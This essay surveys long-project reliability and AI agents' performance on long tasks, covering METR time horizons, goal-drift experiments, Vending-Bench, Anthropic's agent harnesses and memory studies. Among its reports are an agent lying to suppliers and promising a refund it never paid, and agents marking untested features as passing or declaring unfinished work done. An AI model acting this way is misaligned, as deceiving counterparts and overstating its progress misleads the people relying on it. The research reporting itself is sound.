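Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute the order of the table to how much builders can repeat one small unit. A solar farm repeats the same panel many thousands of times, while most nuclear plants are one of a kind. Their explanation is close to Simon's argument about Hora's watches, and it may well be right. But solar farms differ from nuclear plants in other ways, such as size and safety rules, and the solar figure rests on only 41 projects.

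Few big projects meet all their targets. In a summary of their book *How Big Things Get Done* for the Next Big Idea Club, Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner say that nearly 48 per cent finish on budget, 8.5 per cent on budget and on time, and 0.5 per cent on budget, on time and with the promised benefits.

The last figure is probably based on far fewer projects than the first, since records of benefits are scarce. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 public investments but has figures for both costs and benefits for only 327. The rail projects had 34 per cent fewer passengers than expected.

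All these figures compare a project with its own forecast, and a project can miss its forecast and still be worth having. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark cost 45 per cent more than planned but brought in 90 per cent more benefits, so it made a profit. In about 80 per cent of cases, though, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. Forecasts haven't improved either, as Flyvbjerg and Bester found the same bias throughout the 86 years their data covered. Governments employ many planners, yet they seem to show much the same optimism about their projects as the Waterloo students did about their theses.

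### How long organisations last

A long project also needs an organisation that lasts until the end. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics followed the private business establishments that opened in the year to March 2013. After one year 79.6 per cent were still open, after five 50.6 per cent, and after ten 34.7 per cent. Its earlier report, *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), measured survival after 23 years. About 13 per cent reach thirty years, according to Sherwood News (2025). An establishment is usually a single site, so the closures include shops whose parent company carried on.

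Larger companies do not last much better. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. About half disappeared within ten years of listing, and a company's chance of disappearing in any given year was roughly the same however long it had been listed. At that rate, one company in eight remains after thirty years and about one in a thousand after a century.

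Mergers and takeovers account for 45 per cent of these disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8 per cent, so a company that disappears hasn't necessarily failed. A project can survive a takeover if the new owner wants to continue it.

Some kinds of organisation probably do much better. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions that had existed by 1520 and survived in recognisable form. About 70 of them were universities, though the count leaves out universities that closed.

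### The projects that nobody counts

Kerr's list has survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. The shuttle engineers made a similar mistake when they looked only at the flights with damage.

Looking only at finished projects makes institutions seem more successful than they are, and it can also mislead people about why projects succeed. Suppose that 1,000 organisations start thirty-year projects, that 900 of them keep good records, and that records make no difference to the outcome. If 130 projects finish, about 117 will have good records, and a historian who studies only those 130 might conclude that good records led to success. To see the mistake, she would have to look at the 870 failures, of which about 783, the same 90%, also kept good records.

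Failures are harder to find. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator in Texas, after the government had spent about two billion dollars and contractors had dug about 23 of its 87 kilometres of tunnel. Physicists remember the project, but few people visit the tunnel. Smaller failed projects often leave only an entry in someone's accounts.

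Flyvbjerg's figures have the same gap. Only finished projects have a final cost, so his comparisons leave out abandoned ones. He and his co-authors also expect the projects in their data to have gone better than most, because organisations that keep good accounts and share them tend to be better run.

One kind of selection, choosing projects with low cost estimates, makes institutions look worse at estimating than they are. Suppose three bridges will each cost 100, and honest planners estimate 80, 100 and 120. A government that builds only those estimated at 100 or less will build two. It will expect to pay 180 and actually pay 200, an overrun of 11 per cent, though none of the planners was biased. Flyvbjerg and Bester accept that this effect is probably present in their data and difficult to remove.

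The result also depends on when the counting stops. When Daepp and colleagues looked only at companies that both appeared and disappeared within their sixty years of data, half were gone after about seven years. The estimate rose to about ten years when they included the 6,873 companies still in the data at the end. Similarly, a list of Europe's failed building projects made in 1700 would have included Cologne Cathedral, which was finished in 1880.

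## How well do current AI agents keep to a long task?

Current AI agents have existed for only a few years, so none has worked on one project for thirty. Researchers test them on shorter work, measuring how long a task an agent can finish and whether it keeps to its user's goal along the way. An agent can keep to the goal throughout and still fail because it lacks some skill.

### How METR measures the length of a task

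METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, rates a model by its time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine-learning and computer-security tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for successes that it got by cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

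chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 27 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a task of just under seven hours, a 90 per cent chance on a three-hour task, and a 99 per cent chance only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less.

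The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, and has little to do with how long the agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

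METR also counts a task as long only if its parts depend on one another. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because 1,000 people could share them. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows the earlier repairs. These tasks therefore have the dependent steps that define a long-horizon goal, though all of them end within days.

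### Ten times longer each year

METR found in its first paper on the subject, in March 2025, that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The time horizons of public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on a new set of harder tasks with answers that METR can check.

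METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. METR had also guessed how long many of the longest tasks would take a person, because it had no reliable measurement. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months thought this much too low.

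The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, and a consistent error in the human time estimates could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which would also bias the doubling time.

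Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also need not make it harder for AI by the same amount. The statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each multiple of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This probably made some of the early growth in time horizons easier, but current models are well past the 30-minute mark.

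These figures come mostly from software work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating a computer, partly because models have poor vision. At those ratios, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes on such tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

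### Work that nobody can mark automatically

The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year ago were clearly below it.

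The usual explanation is the way companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models can practice programming an enormous amount because a computer can check within seconds whether a program passes its tests. But it takes months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and long projects consist largely of decisions like that, such as Murray's about which senses of a word to separate.

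Companies have begun to publish results on how well agents do in-house work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November post of the same name reported more mixed results. According to Udinmwen's TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), without human help, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

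If agents complete slightly fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, their 50 per cent horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably between two and three hours, about a tenth of METR's longest figure.

The writer Ramez Naam finds an even larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares figures on internal use published by OpenAI and by Google (in the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model) with METR horizons estimated from models' scores on a general index of AI ability. At 80 per cent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, were more than 110 times as long as either company's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

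Naam seems right that METR's horizons don't carry over directly to office work, but his ratios probably overstate how much worse agents do there. He compared the companies' figures with extrapolations, which may account for some of the gap. Using the 80 per cent horizon may also widen it, because success probably falls off more gradually with length on office tasks, where many other things add difficulty. In the formula above, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one if b is 1, but a sixteenth if b is 0.5. If those were the values for METR's tasks and office tasks respectively, a tenfold gap at 50 per cent would become a fortyfold gap at 80.

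The two measures may also time human work differently. METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. If a researcher who has worked on a program for years can fix a fault in two hours, and a newcomer needs eight, an agent that fixes it has done a two-hour task by the researcher's time and an eight-hour task by the newcomer's. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than paid work, and that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

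A test by the research organisation Epoch AI avoids these conversion problems by comparing the models' work with what Epoch expects of its own employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation, and none met that standard.

### Side-quests and vending machines

Agents may fail at office tasks because they do the work badly rather than because they lose sight of the goal, but Google has some evidence that distraction is part of the trouble. Programmers often leave notes in their code marked "TODO", with the number of a reported bug, and forget to remove them after someone has fixed it. People skip these notes, but agents tend to treat them as instructions. *Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) compared the notes agents read in millions of sessions with the status of each bug and with what the user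 had asked for. It found that about 13 per cent of sessions were exposed to such distractions. In the mildest cases an agent wastes time and money on the detour, and in the worst it takes an outdated note as true and builds on it.

Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation by the company Andon Labs, tests how agents handle a task with no natural end. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. No single step is hard, but runs can last more than 20 million tokens, far more than any context window holds. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried. However, it ended its worst run with less than it started with, and every model had runs that collapsed.

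Some agents misread a delivery schedule or forgot orders they had placed. Others got stuck on an irrelevant problem and rarely recovered. One decided that its business had closed, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. The failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so lack of memory was probably not the main cause.

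Later models have been much steadier. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in a second version of the test, which simulates a full year. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than three months earlier, averaged about $5,000. Opus 4.6 kept to the goal of making money throughout the simulated year, but Andon Labs reported that it lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it never paid.

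### Measuring goal drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured how far agents drift from their goal in a simulated investment fund. Instructions at the start of the context window made the agent a portfolio manager with one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every simulated quarter, the agent got new prices and a budget, and bought or sold shares. Some companies suited this goal and others suited the opposing goal of maximising profit, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was pursuing.

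The researchers then applied pressure. The agent received news of competitors doing well and emails from unhappy investors, but none of them told it to change its goal. If it began to buy the wrong shares, it received praise for the new direction. The score was

goal drift = φ(baseline) − φ(test)

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent put into the right companies. An agent that invested 80 per cent correctly when left alone and 60 per cent under pressure scored 0.2. The score ran from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged it over 20 runs.

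All four models in the study drifted to some degree. When the goal was stated plainly, scores under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. The models seem to have favoured the environment, but pressure could move them either way. A more emphatic instruction, calling this the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

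In another version of the test, agents had to set the goal aside for a while and then return to it. An agent might first make money until the fund reached a certain size, then go back to cutting emissions. In this version, an agent could also drift by inaction if it failed to sell the shares it had bought in the first phase. Drift grew as the first phase got longer. Arike and colleagues linked this to pattern-matching: the longer the record in the context window, the more an agent tended to continue what it had been doing instead of going back to the instructions.

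### Catching drift from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba, most of them from 2025. They scored each quarter separately, so that an agent could get back to zero after a lapse:

goal drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right shares − money in wrong shares) / total budget

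An agent with 70 per cent of its budget in the right shares, 20 per cent in the wrong ones and 10 per cent unspent has a drift score of 0.25. Every newer model stayed at about zero over 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the goal of profit. Only GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, drifted.

The researchers then gave the newer models the full transcript of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with the original instructions still at the top, and had them continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting did better. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually named the right goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed it consistently.

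When the transcript also included a long temporary goal of cutting emissions, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently got back to zero within ten quarters. The others put new money into profitable companies but kept their old environmental shares, although their instructions required them to use the whole budget. This incoherence is strange because the agents could say what the goal was and acted on it with half of their money. Their mistake resembles that of the shuttle engineers, who compared each damaged ring with what earlier reviews had accepted.

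Other tests do not reliably predict which models will keep to their original goal when a user openly contradicts it. The researchers measured how often each model followed its original instructions in that situation. The two GPT-5 models did so every time, and Qwen3-235B came next, although it had often drifted in the other tests. Clearer wording helped GPT-5-mini a great deal and most other models only a little.

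The effect also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Menon and colleagues measured drift there as the share of pairs of patients in the wrong order. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, nearly all of them recovered. The researchers think this may be because sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than running a portfolio, or because the simulations differed in length. The models' own values could matter too. (Few people would want an agent that scored zero on this test.)

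Both simulations offer only two goals, and the right action is usually obvious, so they are weak evidence of how agents drift in ordinary work, where the goal may be vague. None of the models tested is from the current generation. But one agent often continues another's work, and the experiment shows that an agent that is reliable from a clean start can be less reliable after a handover.

### Whether longer attempts fail in the same way

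Hägele and colleagues studied how error incoherence, the share of a model's error that varies between attempts, changes with the length of the work and the size of the model. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

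In all of these tests, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers call this their most robust result, but its cause is less clear. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a given problem, its errors became much more incoherent. When the researchers gave it a larger reasoning budget, its errors became slightly less incoherent. So length may do little harm by itself, and a long attempt may often be a sign that the model is already struggling.

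Averaging several attempts reduces the variance in an agent's errors but not the bias. Suppose squared bias is 0.2 and variance is 0.3, so error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 0.6. Averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to 0.03, and error incoherence falls to 0.03/0.23, or 0.13. This works for answers to questions, but it is less useful for an agent that has already deleted a file, because it can't average the deletion with nine attempts in which it kept the file.

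Larger models were not reliably more or less incoherent. Error incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on hard ones. In the optimiser test, larger models learned to pursue the right target faster than they learned to reach it consistently. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that the original summary had singled out the cases where larger models were more incoherent. Across the four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, error incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

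The post's main objection was to the definition, under which a nearly perfect model can count as highly incoherent. A high incoherence score therefore doesn't mean that a model can't pursue a goal. The co-author who conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for systems far more capable than people.

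The researchers revised the post that summarises the paper. They first wrote that making models larger "doesn't imply supercoherence", but now say only that it doesn't imply "errors will be more coherent". They also replaced a closing warning about unpredictable AI with a note that the method needs a well-defined right answer, so it can't measure much about open-ended or hidden goals.

METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how much failures vary from run to run near the edge of a model's ability. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and the model succeeds half the time on tasks with mixed results. Each task it always fails then adds an error of 1, all of it bias, and each mixed task adds an error of 0.5, half of it variance. With equal numbers of both, the error incoherence, or the share of error due to variance, is 0.25 out of 1.5, about 0.17. By this crude measure,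 most of the failures repeat, and running the same agent again would help only on the mixed tasks.

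## Do notes, plans and tests carry an AI agent past its memory limit?

When a project outgrows an agent's context window, later sessions have to work from records made in earlier ones. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. This handover is harder than one in a hospital, where the incoming doctor can still ask the outgoing one questions.

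Engineers at Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website, and ran it in a loop with compaction. The agent didn't produce a finished product. It often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what the half-written code was for. Later in the project, it would start a new session, see that much of the site already worked, and declare the job done.

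### A session that only prepares

In the engineers' remedy, the first session sets up the project for later ones. The agent writes a list of features, a progress file and a script that starts the application. For the chat website, the list had more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat and getting a reply, many with steps for testing them. The agent marks every feature as failing and saves a first version of the project in Git, a program that records successive versions of files.

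Each later session then works through the same steps:

1. Read the progress file and the Git history.
2. Start the application and check that its basic functions still work.
3. Choose the most important unfinished feature on the list.
4. Build that feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. Mark it as passing, save the new version in Git and update the progress file.

The feature list helps keep an agent from stopping too early, because an agent that finds 140 entries still failing at the start of a session has little reason to think the work is complete. The list also records more than the Philological Society's description of its dictionary, which preserved the goal but not each volunteer's progress. The progress file resembles a doctor's handover notes.

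Building one feature at a time is how Hora made watches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one session in ten ruins its work and the next session returns to the last good version in Git. If each good session completes one feature, the 200 features take about 222 sessions. If a single bad session destroyed the whole project, finishing would require 200 good sessions in a row, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion.

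Under the instructions, a coding session may change only whether each entry is marked as passing, and removing or editing a test is unacceptable. This is a weak commitment device, because the agent can still edit the file. The engineers stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, after finding that the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic staff members, note in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that the format does not prevent destructive edits.

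The agent also needed explicit instructions on testing. Without them, it ran small checks on its code and then marked features as complete even when they did not work for a user. It did much better once it had a tool for operating a browser, but it couldn't see some pop-up windows, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

The post gives no success rates and covers only one kind of project, a web application. It makes a good case that these failures happen and that the remedies are sensible, but it can't show how much each remedy helps.

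### Restarting with a clean context

Another fault appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrapped up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Engineers call this "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix it, because the same session continued with a shortened history. Anthropic instead had the harness clear the context window and start a new agent from a structured handover, much as one worker takes over from another at a shift change.

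When the engineers ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer wrapped up its work early, and Anthropic called the resets "dead weight". Prabaker and Wilson date the change one model later, to Opus 4.6. Either way, a better model made the resets unnecessary within months.

Agents still sometimes stop early. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide for developers, suggests telling an agent that its context will be compacted automatically, so that it does not cut a task short to save space.

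### A separate evaluator

An agent can also stop early because it thinks its work is good enough. Anthropic's engineers found that agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. They found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work. People have a similar bias. Buehler's students were too optimistic about their own work but not about other people's.

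In the 2026 harness that Anthropic describes, one agent turns a short request into a product plan, another builds the product, and a third evaluates it. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agree in writing on what will count as finished. For one stage of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria. Once the stage is built, the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would. If the work misses the threshold on any of the evaluator's grading criteria, the builder gets a list of faults to fix.

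The engineers gave this harness and a single agent the same request for a game maker. The single agent's game maker looked right, but its games didn't respond to key presses. The harness built one whose games people could play, but the run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's. Each was run only once, so the result is more an example than a reliable measure of the difference.

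The evaluator was also lenient at first. It would find a real fault, decide it wasn't serious and approve the work. The engineers spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions wherever its judgement differed from theirs. Prabaker and Wilson add that the team prefers not to show the evaluator the builder's reasoning, since the builder's mistaken confidence can carry over to the evaluator.

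*What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) describes a larger comparison by Factory, a company that sells coding agents. Agents rebuilt 24 existing programs from scratch, and could run the originals but not read their code. In one condition, a single agent did everything and decided when to stop. In the other, a separate validator wrote tests before building began, and a coordinating agent used the results to direct the builder. All the roles normally used the same model. The finished programs were then scored on tests that none of the agents had seen.

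| Model | Median score alone | Median score with a validator | Running time alone | Running time with a validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.7 | 89.3 | 8.5 hours | 96 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 45.1 | 75.4 | 9 hours | 64 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6 | 66.2 | 1.5 hours | 24 hours |

One task was to rebuild gdal, a tool for processing maps and satellite images. Fable 5 alone wrote 17,000 lines of code, reproduced 36 per cent of the program's behaviour and stopped with time and budget left. With the validator, it wrote 115,000 lines and reproduced 90 per cent.

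The builder never saw the validator's tests, only descriptions of what was missing. If it had seen the tests, it could have worked only to pass them and neglected whatever they didn't cover, as employees do when an employer pays only for what it can measure.

Luan concludes that the single agents lacked a standard for judging when the work was done, not skill or budget. The results fit that, but the runs with a validator also lasted seven to 16 times as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the standard from that of the extra work. A useful third condition would have sent the single agent back to work each time it stopped, until it had used as much computing as the runs with a validator. Developers already have tools for this, including an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code, described by Prabaker and Wilson, that intercepts the agent's attempt to finish.

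Factory also ran each condition only once per task and model, and it picked the tasks by hand, mostly ones with low earlier scores. A few scores fell with the validator. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol's copy of lnav, a program for reading log files, fell from 43.5 to 20.6. Still, the median scores rose by about 18 to 33 points, which is probably too much for chance to explain.

### Whether stored notes help

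Notes help most clearly when the answer exists nowhere else. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests a small model on questions about an agent's earlier work. Without records of that work, the model got almost none right. It scored 42.8 per cent when software searched the records for relevant passages, and 51.0 per cent when the software could also search notes condensed from those records.

Controlled comparisons are much less encouraging in programming, where an agent can often find what it needs by rereading the code. *REM* (2026) reports results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 99 programming tasks, with and without a memory of related work. With no memory, it solved 24.9 per cent, averaged over three rounds. It solved 23.2 per cent both with a summary chosen as the right one for the task and with a wrong summary.

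The researchers' proposed method gives the agent a short document to read first. If a test fails, it also adds a record of earlier edits for one turn. This method did best, succeeding in 82 of 297 attempts (27.6 per cent), against 74 without memory, a gap that chance could easily produce. The reduction in tokens was larger, at 17 per cent per task.

*One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) tested notes within a single task, using Google's small Gemma 4 model. The harness compacted the conversation at roughly 14,000 tokens, or 36 pages. In 16 runs without memory, the agent exactly repeated an earlier action 83 times. Of those repeats, 53 came after a compaction, so forgetting probably led it to redo some work. But when the harness put the agent's last finding back into the context after each compaction, the agent did not solve a measurably larger share of tasks. The paper also cites VibeMemBench, a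 test in which 11 of 12 pairings of a model with a memory system did no better than the model alone.

Developers often keep a file of standing instructions beside their code for agents to read at the start of each session. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of such practices, cites an experiment with 288 runs in which these files changed the share of correct results by at most about 10 to 15 percentage points, so they could still modestly help or harm.

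These results mostly concern single tasks, or lessons carried from one task to another, so they don't refute the case for Anthropic's progress file. That file is meant for continuing one unfinished project across sessions. An agent that can finish a task in one session has less need of notes.

Agents also often fail to use the notes they have. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) describes an agent whose memory store contained facts relevant to its task. The agent had tools to search the store and explicit guidance, but it looked nothing up in 114 turns.

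The paper reports that models are much worse at remembering to act at the right moment than at recalling stated facts, especially in a long context. It proposes that the harness watch for a cue and insert the right note when it appears. This is an implementation intention, except that software notices the cue. Without such help, people have to do this themselves. One heavy user recorded 59 compactions in 26 days and built a three-level store of files with standing orders for the agent. The system worked only because the user kept enforcing the orders.

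### Notes that mislead

A detailed plan can preserve mistakes as well as good decisions. Prabaker and Wilson say that in the 2025 design, the first session could list hundreds of features, which forced later sessions to carry out mistaken design decisions. The newer planner therefore describes what the product should do and leaves the technical details to the builder. The partial plans Bratman described leave details open for much the same reason.

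Notes also go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a guide to a library of instructions, from its author's own systems, that gave three different counts of the library's contents. Google's outdated "TODO" notes also sent agents on detours. A complete record can also mislead, as when models inherited goal drift from a predecessor's transcript. One remedy is to tie each record to the exact piece of code it describes, so that a change in the code shows which records may be out of date. *EA-Graph* (2026) compares this method with ordinary prose notes and with no memory, using 14 sessions per condition, which is enough to detect only large differences.

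Compaction adds another difficulty, because each summary loses some detail from the last. If every compaction kept 95 per cent of the details that matter, for example, about 60 per cent would be left after ten. Anthropic points out that an agent also has to choose what to keep before it knows what comes next. Murray had no full log to consult when he took over the dictionary, but Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents saves one outside the context window. This avoids part of the problem, because an agent can reread the events before a particular step.

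### What better models made unnecessary

AI agents have made much of their progress on long tasks with very little harness. METR measures time horizons with a minimal harness, so the gains it records come mostly from the models. Prabaker and Wilson point out that even with this harness, the horizon rose from about one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

Better models have also made parts of the harness unnecessary. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped dividing the work into stages, and the builder still worked coherently for more than two hours. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted over 80 per cent of the standing instructions in Claude Code for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Claude Opus 5 checks its work without a reminder, and old instructions to verify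 everything make it waste time.

The evaluator remained useful on harder work. In a test with Opus 4.6, which took about four hours and cost $124, the agents built a program for composing music. The evaluator found that the record button switched on and off but recorded nothing. It could not hear the music, though, so it could not check how the music sounded, and the people who listened thought it was poor.

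Factory's results suggest that harnesses still matter a great deal on large tasks, even for strong models. The three models' median scores were within 12 points of each other when they worked alone, while adding a validator raised each model's median by at least 17.6 points. The comparison favours the harness, though, because the runs with a validator also used more computing.

Developers can't easily tell in advance which parts of a harness still help. The engineer behind the game maker first tried to simplify his harness by cutting most of it at once. The results got worse and he could not tell which missing part had caused this, so he then removed one component at a time. Anthropic's current guide for developers still recommends most of the 2025 design, including the special first session, the tests, the setup script and the progress notes. But it now adds that starting with a fresh context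 may work better than compaction, because the latest models are so good at working out a project's state from its files.

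## Do teams of AI agents finish what a single agent cannot?

Anthropic's and Factory's harnesses divide a job among two or three agents, each with its own role. Other developers run dozens of agents at once, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported a run with a thousand. Extra agents can check each other's answers, pass on discoveries, or get more done in an hour. They can also repeat or overwrite each other's work. Each one costs money, so a fair comparison is between a team and one agent, or several working separately, with the same resources.

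### A million moves without a mistake

Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D discs takes 2^D − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 and 20 take 1,048,575. Earlier researchers had found that the leading models of 2025 could write out the moves for five or six discs, but nearly always failed with more.

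In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disc Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent made only one move, a smaller unit of work than the ten-part units built by Simon's watchmaker Hora. The software gave the agent the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The agent replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next agent. No agent needed a long history, so none could lose its place in one.

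Splitting up the job still leaves more than a million chances to make a mistake. So the software collected answers from several agents for each move and counted them as votes. An answer won as soon as it had k more votes than any other. The software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and requested a new one. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones, probably because an agent that writes so much about one simple move is already confused.

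Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. The chance of getting through s moves without a mistake is then

success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right, a wrong vote is 99 times less likely than a right one, so each vote added to the lead required to win makes a wrong move about 99 times less likely to be chosen.

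| Lead required (k) | Chance that a wrong move wins | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes about 4.1 answers per move on average, so the developer pays about four times as much, and the chance of success rises from almost zero to almost 100%. A task a hundred times as long would need a lead of only five votes.

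Voting works much less well on larger pieces. If each agent wrote out 1,000 moves and got each one right 99 per cent of the time, only about one agent in 23,000 would produce a perfect list. The software would have to collect tens of thousands of lists before it had two correct ones that matched. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

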